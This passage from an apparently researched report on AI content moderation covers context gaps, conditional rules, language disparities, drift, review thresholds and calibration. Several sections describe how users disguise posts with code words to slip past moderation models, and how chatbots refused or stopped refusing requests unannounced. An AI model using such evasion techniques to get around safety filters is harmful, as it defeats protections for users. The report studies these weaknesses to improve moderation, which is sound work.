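"Pete parks behind the library on Tuesdays" is harmless on a town forum, but it could be a threat as a reply to someone who has just said that Pete needs to be taught a lesson. Singh and colleagues found that 96% of the posts Bluesky labelled rude and 79% of those it labelled threats were replies. A test that omits the thread therefore leaves out context for the posts where these violations are most common, and Chou and colleagues left out replies altogether.

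The effect of the missing thread is hard to judge. Singh and colleagues, reading posts in isolation, agreed with 91% of Bluesky's labels on posts that began a thread but only 72% of those on replies. They attribute the gap partly to missing context, which their annotators often noted they needed. But the replies were mostly cases of rudeness and intolerance, on which people disagree anyway. For intolerance and threats separately, the researchers agreed with Bluesky slightly more often on replies than on opening posts, though there were few opening posts to compare. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the different mix of labels on replies.

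Missing context can also keep a test from counting a model's mistakes. If annotators can't tell that the reply about Pete's parking habits is a threat, they will mark it as safe, and a model that passes it will be scored as correct. ModerationBench's recall figures may therefore be too high for replies. Including the thread in the prompt barely helped GPT-5.2 on PluRule.

Some rules concern a person's conduct over time. Majumdar and colleagues excluded spam from ModerationBench because it depends on how an account behaves. A friendly invitation to look at a website becomes spam when an account posts it two hundred times. Bluesky also forbids persistently targeting someone, which a person can do through messages that are each quite mild. A model that sees one message at a time can't catch these violations, no matter how well it interprets each one. The platform would have to give it the account's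 recent posts, or count the messages with ordinary software.

Pictures cause a similar problem when the meaning depends on both the image and the text, as in the Polish post about curtains that hang themselves. Even a model that can process both may return no answer. When given the written policy, Gemini 3.5 gave no answer on up to 0.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled, and this rose to 11.4% when its prompt contained past decisions. Google's safeguards had blocked these prompts, most often those involving sexual images.

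Text can set off such filters too. In Chou and colleagues' test for threats, Microsoft's content filter stopped 324 posts from reaching GPT-4o. The researchers counted every blocked post as a detected violation, which is sensible, but it means that GPT-4o's score includes posts the model never processed. A platform also has to decide how to treat blocked posts. If its software treats a missing answer as "safe", it could leave up some of the worst posts because they were too explicit to get past the filter.

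People who know that a platform uses automated moderation also sometimes disguise their posts deliberately to get past it.

### Recognising the evidence but not what follows from it

A model can have all the relevant facts and still reach the wrong decision, especially when the rule has conditions and exceptions. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests where such decisions go wrong. It breaks public policies from Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury into 93 "atomic" rules, each a single condition that a post either meets or doesn't. One condition might be that a photograph shows a serious wound, and another that the post is raising awareness of violence.

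They also recorded 92 relations between these rules, of four kinds:

- **Gating:** one condition must hold before another rule applies. For example, a picture of an injury is forbidden only if the post celebrates the violence.
- **Override:** one rule cancels another, as when an exemption for raising awareness permits a picture that would otherwise be forbidden.
- **Threshold:** one rule changes how strictly another applies, for instance by allowing a picture behind a warning label.
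- **Independent:** both rules matter, but neither affects the other.

The test has 2,166 cases, each an image with text. In 1,248 of them a necessary fact is missing, such as whether the audience includes children or whether the purpose is medical, so the right response is that the case can't yet be decided. The researchers then supply several versions of the missing fact and ask for a verdict on each.

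The table shows some of the models. Every column but the last gives F1, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally. The last column gives the share of cases in which a model got the verdict right under every version of the missing fact.

| | Which conditions are met? | How are the rules related? | Is there enough evidence? | Verdict with the missing fact supplied | Every verdict right for the same case |
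|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.3 | 63.4 | 58.6 | 67.1 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.8 | 64.8 | 38.6 | 62.6 | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.8 | 55.5 | 51.7 | 64.0 | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.8 | 35.2 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 33.2% |
| LLaVAGuard-7B | 55.9 | 4.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 | 13.8% |
| Human experts | 91.2 | 86.7 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 84.2% |

Models did best at recognising what a post showed or said. On conditions about visible content alone, LLaVAGuard, a small model trained for safety, scored highest at 83.7, and Claude scored 82.8. Yet LLaVAGuard scored zero on override and threshold relations, so it couldn't work out, for example, how an exemption changed what the platform should do about a wound it had recognised.

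Lu and colleagues call relations the main bottleneck, but that may overstate what the relations task shows, because it asks a model to sort rules into the researchers' own four categories. A model might apply an exemption correctly without knowing to call it an "override". The verdicts are better evidence. Even with the missing fact supplied, no model got every version right for more than 35.4% of cases, compared with 84% for the experts. Models often gave a reasonable answer under one purpose or audience and failed to change it under another, much as they did when Song and colleagues switched the policy for an image.

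These failures can cause either missed violations or wrongful removals. A post might show a man injured in a fight, with the caption "About time." Under the gating rule above, the post is a violation because it celebrates the injury. A model that recognises the wound but reads the caption as neutral will leave the post up. If the model instead reacts to the wound and ignores the condition, it will correctly remove this post but also wrongly remove a newspaper's photograph of the same man. The main results in *RuleSafe-VL* combine the two errors, so they show that models handle conditions badly but not how many violations they would miss.

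Stating the rules and their relations in the prompt helped most models judge whether the evidence was sufficient, but by 5.5 points at most, and GPT-5.4 got 3.8 points worse. Asking for reasoning first had mixed effects and lowered Claude's score by 4.4 points. Lu and colleagues suspect that the strongest models force a decision when they should wait. When the text and image were not enough even together, GPT-5.4 was right only 11% of the time and Claude 7%. But these models did little better when the text and the image were each sufficient alone (16% and 8%). That looks more like general difficulty judging what counts as enough evidence than a habit of deciding too soon.

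One weakness of the test is that GPT-5.5 and a Claude 4.6 model gave provisional labels to every case. Experts decided the cases where the labels differed, but checked only a sample of 300 where the labels all agreed. Mistakes shared by both models could therefore remain in the unchecked cases, which would inflate the scores of Claude and perhaps GPT-5.4. The gap between models and experts is probably still real, since this flaw would make it look smaller.

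### One language over-moderated, another under-moderated

A model can miss a violation because it processes the post's language poorly. Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology explained on a panel, reported in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), that Swahili, Tamil and Quechua have millions of speakers but supply relatively little training text. A model trained mostly on English may also do badly when people switch between languages in a single conversation. These problems may help explain why the systems that Sabadin and colleagues tested did little better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters.

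Missed violations depend on what a company chooses to build for each language as well as on training data. The best-documented example is Meta's record during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a consultancy on business and human rights, and gave it access to internal data, staff and individual cases. BSR (2022) found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and left up more violations in Hebrew.

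Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. It had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the crisis, and cases then rose as much as tenfold on the worst days. Meta's rules incorporated legal obligations about designated terrorist organisations, so its systems flagged more Arabic posts. BSR suggested that the Arabic classifier might make more errors on Palestinian Arabic, and that some posts might have gone to reviewers who didn't know the dialect. A contractor also mistakenly blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which people were using to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade.

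Meta made both errors in both languages. It left up some Arabic posts inciting violence against Israelis, and it wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts. BSR had no figures for how much violating content each country produced, and Meta had no measure of under-enforcement. The finding about Hebrew therefore rests on interviews and internal documents more than on a count. It is still convincing, because the missing classifier and staff are good reasons to expect missed violations.

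A platform is less likely to lack automated detection in Arabic or Hebrew if it uses a language model that reads both. The model could still detect violations much better in one language than in the other, and an average across languages would hide the difference. In its final update on BSR's recommendations, Meta (2025) reported that since November 2024 it had been sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand each post's dialect. Meta expected this to reduce errors but gave no results.

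BSR also proposed that Meta track how common hate speech is against each targeted group, but Meta declined, saying that other work took priority. In 2021, organisations that monitor antisemitism had reported clear violations that Meta failed to remove. BSR could not tell whether such posts had become more common, because Meta did not count them separately.

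## What happens when slang, norms and rules change

A moderation system can get worse even if the platform doesn't change it. People invent new insults, and some old insults become less offensive. The platform may also rewrite its rules, or the company that supplies its model may replace that model with a newer one. Each of these changes can cause policy drift, but they don't all cause the same errors. For instance, new slang mostly leads to missed violations, while a relaxed rule leads to wrongful removals.

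### The million posts, a year later

In the earlier example, 5,000 posts a day break the platform's rules, and its system catches 4,500 of them. Suppose that a year later 40% of the violations use new wording, and the system catches only 30% of those. It now catches 600 of these 2,000 posts and still catches 90% of the other 3,000, or 2,700, so it misses 1,700 violations a day instead of 500.

Suppose instead that the wording stays the same but the platform changes a rule. If it relaxes the rule so that 1,000 of the 5,000 violations become permitted, an unchanged system will still remove 900 of them. If it tightens the rule so that 1,000 permitted posts become violations, the system may catch none of them.

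| | Violations | Caught | Missed | Wrongful removals | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |
| New wording | 5,000 | 3,300 | 1,700 | 500 | 66% | 87% |
| Relaxed rule | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 1,400 | 90% | 72% |
| Tightened rule | 6,000 | 4,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 75% | 90% |

A platform that watched only precision would hardly notice the new wording. Staff measure precision by rechecking some of the posts that the system removes, so they never check the posts it misses. The misses lower precision only slightly, by reducing the number of correct removals while the 500 mistakes stay the same. If staff recheck 200 removals a week, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a fall of three points could easily be chance. Removals also drop from 5,000 to 3,800 a day, but a manager might take that as a sign that users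 are behaving better. To find the problem, somebody has to read posts that the system left up.

The relaxed rule is easier to spot only if the staff who recheck removals know about the change. If they still apply the old rule, they will count those 900 posts as correct removals and report a precision of 90%.

### New words for old meanings

Some people on TikTok and elsewhere write "unalive" instead of "kill" or "die" because they believe the platform's software will suppress the plain word. Such language is commonly called algospeak. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, point out that it reverses the usual purpose of a code, since its users want to be understood by people but not by machines.

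Researchers wrote 20 short sentences of misinformation about COVID-19, such as a claim that masks starve the brain of oxygen, and disguised up to five words in each. They then asked seven language models whether the sentences contained misinformation. With GPT-4o-mini, the model they describe in most detail, about three code words were enough for half of the sentences to go undetected. With paraphrases or abbreviations, it took more than four. Altered spelling hardly worked, and the model still flagged over 80% of the sentences with five respelled words. Unlike an arbitrary code word, a respelled word usually resembles the original, which gives a clue to its meaning.

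The researchers also asked the models to restore the original words. When a sentence contained one code word, GPT-4o-mini restored it only 40% of the time but still flagged most of those sentences, presumably because the rest of the sentence was enough to justify the flag. A writer who wants to evade the model therefore has to disguise several words, and at some point human readers can't understand the message either. Fillies and colleagues estimated that point with models rather than people, so they can't say how much disguise real readers would tolerate.

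A code word is useful only once strangers understand it, and by then it has probably appeared in enough public posts for moderators to learn it or for developers to include it in the next model's training data. The experiment used unfamiliar code words, so it is a better guide to the first weeks of a new code than to an established one such as "unalive", which is years old and almost certainly in the training data of current models.

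An established code word is hard to moderate because people use it for different purposes. Someone who posts "It's a year since my brother unalived himself" is grieving, and may have chosen the word to avoid a wrongful removal. Someone else may use it in a threat. Banning the word would remove both posts. It is better to define the word for the model and have it apply the same rule as it would to "kill" or "die".

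### Old words with new meanings

Familiar words can also become insults. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "gammon", which once meant only ham and is now also a political insult in Britain. A system that recognizes only the first meaning will miss the insult.

Words that become insults usually keep their old meaning as well, as Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *HALTT*. People still write about snowflakes in winter and ratchets in workshops, although both words are now also insults. If a platform bans the word "snowflake", it will also remove weather reports that use it. Franzese and colleagues searched more than 20,000 entries from existing lists of abusive language for words that had gained a hostile meaning and identified 19. These words have 117 recorded meanings, 73 neutral and 44 hostile. A language model that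 reads the whole sentence should be able to tell most of these meanings apart, though the researchers didn't test a moderation system.

A slur can also gain an acceptable use when a group reclaims it, and a system that relies on the word's older use then removes posts that the rules allow. Defining reclaimed use in the prompt helped some models and hurt others, as described earlier. Among the decisions that changed with the definition, Chance and Chang found more right than wrong for each of the three slurs with Gemma 2, but generally more wrong than right with Llama 3 and WildChat, an older open model.

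The explanations changed more than the decisions. After the researchers supplied the definitions, the models repeated wording from the definitions in their reasons for both labels. The word "reclamatory", which appeared only in the prompt containing the definitions, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a post containing the n-word was *derogatory*. A moderator who edits a rule and then reads a few explanations could easily conclude that the model is applying the rule when it is only repeating the rule's words. Newer models may well use definitions better, but platforms should still check the decisions rather than the explanations.

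### Testing systems on later posts

Researchers can measure this kind of drift by training a system on posts from one period and testing it on posts from a later one. They did this with classifiers before language models became common. According to Franzese and colleagues, Florio and colleagues reported in 2020 that the F1 scores of hate-speech models fell by more than 10–15% on posts far in time from their training data.

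More recently, *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also tested a small classifier rather than a large language model. The classifier was trained on earlier comments from Civil Comments, a collection from news sites, and tested on 6,500 comments from 2017. The toxic comments it missed made up 7.7% of the test set, 1.2 percentage points more than on the earlier comments. Attacks on people's identity had become about three percentage points more common.

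An alarm based on the overall mix of letters in the comments did not go off, because that mix had hardly changed. Xin and colleagues conclude that a platform should watch particular kinds of harm as well as language in general. That seems right, although their alarm was not very sensitive. It also did not go off when they tested a second classifier on posts that people had written to fool such systems, even though that classifier caught only 71% of the toxic ones. The measures that did reveal the problem in the 2017 comments relied on labels for toxicity and identity attacks, which a platform in daily operation would have to wait for people to supply.

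Neither *DriftGuard* nor *Hatevolution* traces its results to particular words. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 language models and classifiers on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o had the best average score, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 for 2017 to 0.60 for 2022, and most of the others' scores fell too. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on older associations, such as the link between "gammon" and ham.

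Much of that decline may instead come from a change in the mix of posts. Hateful posts seem to have made up about half of the 2017 sample but only about 30% of the 2022 sample, judging by the scores of one small model that apparently labelled everything harmless. If a model caught 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 30% of the others in both years, its F1 on hateful posts would fall from 0.76 to 0.64 from the change in mix alone. Most models' F1 on harmless posts rose over the same years, which fits this explanation. GPT-4o's training data also run to October 2023, so none of the posts were newer than the data it learned from.

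In a second experiment, Di Bonaventura and colleagues replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", that kept the meaning the same. GPT-4o's classification changed for 9% of the sentences and Perspective's for 3%. Some of those changes might also have happened with a familiar synonym, since models are sensitive to wording. A proper time-split test of a current language model would use posts written after its training cutoff, with a similar share of violations in each period.

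### When the platform amends a rule

Drift is easier to study when it comes from an amended rule, because researchers can keep the posts the same. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such a change using 50,000 posts from Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform also known as RedNote. Twenty moderators rated how far each post set men and women against each other, on a four-level scale from safe to high risk. The researchers then added four exemptions to the policy, including one for posts about heartbreak that show no hostility and another for factual accounts of an individual that don't generalise to all men or all women. The exemptions changed the correct rating of 10,000 posts.

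The table shows how often four systems gave a safe post one of the three risky ratings.

| System | Original policy | With the exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| General model with the policy in its prompt | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Model shown past decisions that stay fixed | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Model fine-tuned for the task | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| CaseLaw, using past decisions with updated ratings | 11.7% | 12.0% |

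The fine-tuned model's wrongful flags more than doubled, as one would expect of a model that had learned the old, stricter rule. The general model's results hardly changed, but it was already wrong nearly half the time.

CaseLaw rates posts by comparing them with past cases. One model summarises each post in a fixed format and keeps its most suspicious phrases word for word. Software then finds the 16 most similar cases in a library of past decisions. Each case that is similar enough counts as a vote for its own rating, and if none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and correct their ratings without changing the models.

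Lu and colleagues call this "training-free", but some cases still need new ratings. The library holds 40,000 cases, and about 8,000 of them needed new ratings if the exemptions affected the same share of the library as of the whole collection. The comparison may also make CaseLaw look better than it is, since the researchers don't make clear whether the fine-tuned model received the new exemptions or any of the new ratings. It would be fairer to retrain that model on the same corrected cases and then compare both systems' accuracy and cost.

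In January 2025, Meta rewrote its hate-speech policy and renamed it "Hateful Conduct". The new version allows more speech about immigration and gender, including allegations of mental illness based on someone's gender or sexual orientation. Meta also said it would stop automatically searching for less severe violations of its rules and would generally wait for users to report them.

A classifier trained on labels from before January 2025 would keep removing posts that Meta's new policy allowed. Meta therefore had to retrain these classifiers on new labels, make them act less often or switch them off for the newly allowed speech. It also had to give human reviewers new instructions. If the people who rechecked the reviewers' decisions had kept using the old policy, they would have counted correct decisions as mistakes.

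Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75% since the company began its effort to reduce them. The prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most areas, but violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook. Meta attributed this increase to changes it had made to reduce mistakes, so in at least one area, reducing wrongful removals meant leaving up more violations. The company responded with measures that included better guidance on enforcement.

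These results don't show what effect the new hateful-conduct policy had. Meta gave no separate figure for hateful conduct in that report, and it had changed its detection methods along with the rule, so either change could have caused the fall in mistakes. Prevalence is also a poor guide when a rule has changed, because it counts only violations of the current rule. In the million-post example, relaxing the rule cuts prevalence by posts from 0.5% to 0.4% on the day it takes effect, even if people write the same things. To learn whether immigrants or transgender people now see more abuse, Meta would have to judge samples from before and after January 2025 by the same standard.

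### When the model changes

When a supplier updates its model, a platform can get different decisions from the same rules and prompt, as with the two versions of GPT-4o compared earlier.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes over a summer, though in chatbot models rather than in platform moderation. Every two weeks, they asked the models to repeat the text of the same 3,121 Wikipedia pages and counted the refusals. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and its successor, GPT-5, refused 1.2%, in line with OpenAI's announcement that the new model would refuse less.

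Other changes came without an announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two pages about abortion. Each topic covers only about ten pages, so a few refusals can change the percentage a lot, and a model may answer the same request differently on different days. The researchers therefore repeated a few requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 never reproduced the page on abortion in full and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. These results are good evidence that some refusals were consistent, but they also show that a single run can be misleading.

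Most of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, which has little to do with moderation. Dai and colleagues also monitored OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text for hate, violence and other harms and is much closer to what a platform would use. Its behaviour stayed constant between published updates. A platform that uses a dedicated service may therefore face less risk from unannounced changes than one that relies on a chatbot model, though this evidence covers only one supplier over a few months.

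Platforms can't predict whether a model update will increase wrongful removals or missed violations. GPT-4o's update made it more lenient towards Reddit comments, while GPT-4.1 became stricter about one political topic. A platform can protect itself by staying on one version, where the supplier allows this, and by testing the new version on labelled posts before switching. It should also read the posts on which the two versions disagree.

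A platform can keep using a fixed model version only as long as the supplier runs it. Perspective's users will lose access at the end of the year. Jigsaw's notice offers no direct help with moving to another service, and Jigsaw handled requests for usage or higher quotas only until February. A newspaper that hides comments with a Perspective score above 0.8 can't simply use the same threshold with a replacement, because the two systems' scores don't mean the same thing. It needs its own labelled comments to find a new threshold, and a small publisher may have none.

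The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. Chance and Chang found that systems differed so much on reclaimed slurs that, in their view, whether a post stays up depends more on who supplies a platform's moderation system than on the platform's stated policy. The closure also affects researchers, because nobody will be able to run Perspective on new posts.

### Keeping a system up to date

Editing the prompt is the quickest remedy, and it may be enough for a new exemption or a single code word. But the results on reclaimed slurs show that an edit may have little effect or the wrong one, so the platform needs labelled posts to test it on. Updating past decisions has a more direct effect in a system like CaseLaw, where the cases themselves decide the outcome, but the system needs a large and varied library. When Lu and colleagues cut theirs from 40,000 cases to 1,000, the average F1 fell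 from 84 to 64 out of 100. It fell to about 70 when three-quarters of the cases had near-duplicates in the library. A new insult that suddenly became popular would produce hundreds of near-duplicates, so someone has to choose a few good examples and leave out the rest.

A glossary in the prompt works particularly well for coded words, since one line can explain a word that a model couldn't decode by reasoning. Each entry should give the harmless meaning along with the hostile one, or the platform will again remove harmless posts such as weather reports. Glossaries also go out of date quickly. The modern posts that *HALTT* draws on run only to 2024, so a word coined this year won't be in it. A forum's moderators could keep a much shorter list of words that cause trouble there and revise it every month.

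Web search could supply meanings that nobody has added yet, though there is less evidence for this than for the other remedies. In the *GMP* study described earlier, search led one model to reclassify a boast as demeaning to women, but one case is weak evidence. Search is likely to work best for slang that people have already explained online, and it may return a word's most notorious meaning when the writer intended the ordinary one.

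Retraining takes longer but doesn't require starting again. Xin and colleagues updated their classifier with just 800 comments. Most were comments it was likely to get wrong, including harmless ones it might flag, and the rest were ones it was unsure about. Recall on the 2017 comments rose from 84.5% to 87.8%, compared with only 85.0% after an update with 800 randomly chosen comments, half of them toxic. The size of this advantage is a little uncertain because the published figures for the random update are inconsistent. Its recall implies that the toxic comments it missed made up 7.5% of the test set, but the paper gives 5.0%. Choosing the most likely mistakes also required knowing which comments were toxic, so the method reduces training time more than it reduces the need for human judgment.

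User reports can reveal a word that nobody on the staff knows. The people it targets often recognise a new insult first, and a moderator who sees the same unfamiliar word in several reports can search recent posts for it. But reports arrive late, and people who share abuse among themselves have no reason to report it. Users also report posts they merely disagree with, so someone who knows the community has to confirm what the word means before the platform acts on it.

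Nearly all of these remedies depend on people who know the current rules and slang, and many platforms now employ fewer of them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues describe a shift in which human moderators mostly handle borderline cases and appeals or label training data. When reviewers decided on ordinary posts, their decisions also served as fresh labels. If a platform cuts their jobs, it loses many of those labels, and the rest come from an unusual selection of posts. Borderline cases are posts that the model classified with low confidence, and appeals mostly concern posts that it removed. A threat in a new code that the model classifies as harmless with high confidence is unlikely to be in either group. Neumann, Turk and colleagues don't measure how much moderation worsens when human reviewers leave. A platform can avoid part of the problem by paying reviewers to label some ordinary posts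 every week, even when the model seems to be working well.

Meta expects more advanced models to keep up better with changing language. *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (Meta, 2026) describes systems that follow fast-changing slang, regional code words and the shifting meanings of emoji, in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta's staff continue to train the systems and monitor their accuracy after launch. A large recent model can probably recognize far more slang than a classifier trained on one company's labels. But Meta gives no figures for how accuracy changes between updates, or for how long a new code word circulates before its systems catch most posts that use it.

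## Thresholds, speed and the cases sent to people

Even a model that is up to date on the latest slang can only estimate how likely a post is to break a rule. The platform has to decide how high the estimate must be before it acts, and when to have a person review the post first. Both decisions depend on how harmful wrongful removals and missed violations would be.

### Deriving the threshold

Call the probability that a post breaks the rules *q*, the cost of a wrongful removal *W* and the cost of a missed violation *M*. Removing the post is a mistake with probability 1 − *q*, so its expected cost is (1 − *q*) × *W*. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. Removal is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

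*q* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

If a wrongful removal and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the platform gives a wrongful removal a weight of 10 and a miss a weight of 5, the threshold is 10/(10 + 5), or about 0.67. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the platform doesn't have to express the harm of either mistake in money.

The harm done by mistakes differs greatly between rules, so one threshold can't suit them all. Suppose a wrongful removal always does 10 units of harm. The threshold that minimizes expected harm is about 0.01 if missing an image of child sexual exploitation does 1,000 units, and about 0.91 if missing a mild insult does 1. A platform that used 0.67 for both would leave up many images of abuse and delete a lot of harmless teasing.

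A threshold of 0.01 will remove some images that are 98% likely to be innocent. That may be acceptable if removal means hiding a picture for an hour until somebody checks it. It would be indefensible if the platform also closed the account and reported its owner to the police, because the harm from those mistakes would be far greater than 10. Each action therefore needs its own threshold, even when they all enforce the same rule.

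### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose the platform can send a post to a person who is always right, at a cost of 1. With the original costs of 10 and 5, leaving a post up has a lower expected cost than review when 5*q* is less than 1, which means *q* is below 0.2. Removing it has a lower expected cost than review when 10(1 − *q*) is less than 1, which means *q* is above 0.9. The system decides those posts itself and sends posts with *q* between 0.2 and 0.9 to people.

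Real reviewers make mistakes. If they are wrong about one post in ten, whether or not it breaks the rules, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.1 × 10(1 − *q*) + 0.1 × 5*q*, or 2 − 0.5*q*. The range of *q* in which a post is worth sending to them shrinks to between 0.36 and 0.84. If they were wrong more than 35% of the time, review would never lower the expected cost. An error rate that high is plausible for the kind of post on which Majumdar and colleagues' two reviewers usually disagreed.

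A full queue also narrows the range of scores sent to people. If reviewers can't read every post between 0.2 and 0.9, reading one means leaving another unread, so the platform should treat a review as costing more than 1. It can raise that cost until the remaining posts fit the time available. As the cost rises, the range shrinks toward 0.67, where the expected cost of letting the system decide is highest. A company that cuts human review, as Meta has, is in effect raising the cost of a review, even if no one does the calculation.

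| Reviewers | Leave up below | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always right, cost 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Wrong about one post in ten, cost 1 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Always right, but a full queue raises the price to 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Always right, cost 1, but half of a violation's harm happens while it waits | 0.40 | 0.72 |

The last row assumes that a post stays visible until a reviewer reaches it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) includes this delay in a formal model. Earlier models assumed that a person answers immediately and that each review carries a fixed penalty. The paper also accounts for people labelling only the posts the algorithm sends them, which is why a few posts below the lower threshold should go to reviewers too.

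To improve how posts are chosen for review, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict whether a language model's decision was right. The predictions used the probabilities of the language model's possible answers, its stated confidence and whether it had called the case inconclusive. They tested this on about 900 decisions by GPT-4o mini, 150 of them wrong. The usual method sends a post to review when the language model's two most likely answers have similar probabilities. It sent 331 posts to review, while the second model sent 148 and seems to have caught a similar number of errors.

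The reported savings are less convincing. Bachar and colleagues put the total cost at $127 without review and $38 with it. But their formula adds the cost of each error that gets through and subtracts the same amount for each error a reviewer catches, which makes review look too cheap. The reviews and the remaining errors alone cost roughly $120. Review barely paid for itself because they priced each review at 64% of the cost of an error. It would be much better value for a platform where mistakes do more damage.

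### Whether 0.9 means 0.9

These calculations all assume that the model is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 are violations. Hu found that all six general models in *Safety-Flag* were overconfident. A common correction, temperature scaling, converts the model's probability to log-odds, divides by a number called the temperature and converts the result back to a probability. Hu chose a temperature for each model using half of the test items and checked it on the other half. The scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between about a sixth and a third of its original size.

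The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.62 at 9.0. In the example with perfect reviewers, a post that the system would have removed by itself now goes to a person. Scaling does not move any score across 0.5, so a platform that only takes the model's more likely answer would see no change.

Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the posts unchanged, and that order determines how much reviewers can help. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the decisions for human review, the error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B. For OLMo it fell only from 32% to 25%, although OLMo had one of the smallest calibration errors of the six models. OLMo's confidence was about right on average but did not reliably separate its mistakes from its correct decisions.

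The rarity of violations on a live platform affects what a model's scores mean, as well as its precision. On a test set like Hu's, where half the posts are harmful, a calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% probability that a post breaks the rules. If only 0.5% of a platform's posts break the rules, and the posts otherwise resemble those in the test, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 4%. The platform would remove about 22 permitted posts for each violation at that score. It therefore has to calibrate the scores on a sample of its own traffic, and check them again when the traffic changes.

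The same problem exists when a model answers only yes or no, but it is harder to see. If gpt-5.4-mini's error rates in Hu's test held for the million posts in the earlier example, it would catch about 4,000 violations and flag about 96,500 permitted posts. Removing everything it flagged would be better than doing nothing only if a missed violation did at least 24 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. OpenAI doesn't let customers see the probabilities behind that model's answers, so a platform that wants to flag fewer permitted posts by raising the threshold can only ask the model to state its confidence. In Hu's tests of open models, stated confidence was better calibrated than the underlying probabilities but worse at picking out errors.

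Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably help. Bachar and colleagues found that it raised the models' confidence and made calibration worse, so they left it out of their main results. Mazzoni and Failla found with Jev that one confidence level doesn't carry over between tasks.

### Confident answers to disputed questions

*Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models become less sure when people disagree. Five trained annotators labelled each of 10,753 tweets as offensive or not, and the majority's answer was taken as correct. The six commercial models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, were right on average about 88% of the time when the annotators were unanimous, 72% when one dissented and 57% when they split three to two. For example, three annotators thought a tweet telling readers to "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" was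 acceptable, and two did not.

A sixth annotator would probably agree with a three-to-two majority no more than about 60% of the time, so the models, at 57%, did nearly as well as another person would have. It is more troubling that they labelled as offensive more than half of the tweets that a bare majority had found acceptable. A platform that enforced a rule against offensive language this way would tend to remove posts in close cases.

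The models were also overconfident. Lu and colleagues ran each model at five levels of randomness, from none to high, and measured its confidence as the share of answers that were "offensive". Even on disputed tweets, the models mostly gave the same answer at every setting. For GPT-4o, the mean squared difference between this confidence and the share of annotators who said "offensive" was 0.05 on unanimous tweets and 0.19 on disputed ones. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have given 0.01 on the disputed tweets.

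This method somewhat exaggerates confidence, because a model sampled with little randomness nearly always repeats its most likely answer, even when that answer has only a 60% probability. The models are also old, and the tweets come from a single collection. But if newer models behave similarly, using confidence to choose which posts people review will fail on the posts that most need human review. A tweet that divides people almost evenly might get a confidence score of 0.97, and the system would remove it without sending it to a person.

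Training on disputed posts helped a little. When Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the small Llama 3 model only on three-to-two tweets, its squared difference on such tweets fell from 0.23 to 0.17. Its accuracy on them rose by only about two points, which is expected because these tweets hardly have a right answer to learn.

People can disagree because they are unsure or because each is sure of a different answer. *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze* (2025) separates the two by asking annotators how confident they are, and finds that they affect models differently. Platforms should also handle the two kinds of disagreement differently. Showing a reviewer the rest of the thread may settle a case where people are unsure, but it won't settle whether the mayor in the town forum counts as a member or a public figure, because the rule doesn't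 cover that question.

The system that Bachar and colleagues tested can roughly distinguish missing evidence from a gap in the policy. If the model answers that it lacks evidence, the post goes to a senior reviewer, and if it answers that the policy's definition doesn't cover the case, the policy staff are told. The second route is useful because reviewers might otherwise keep deciding the same question in different ways without anyone fixing the rule.

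### When there is no time to ask

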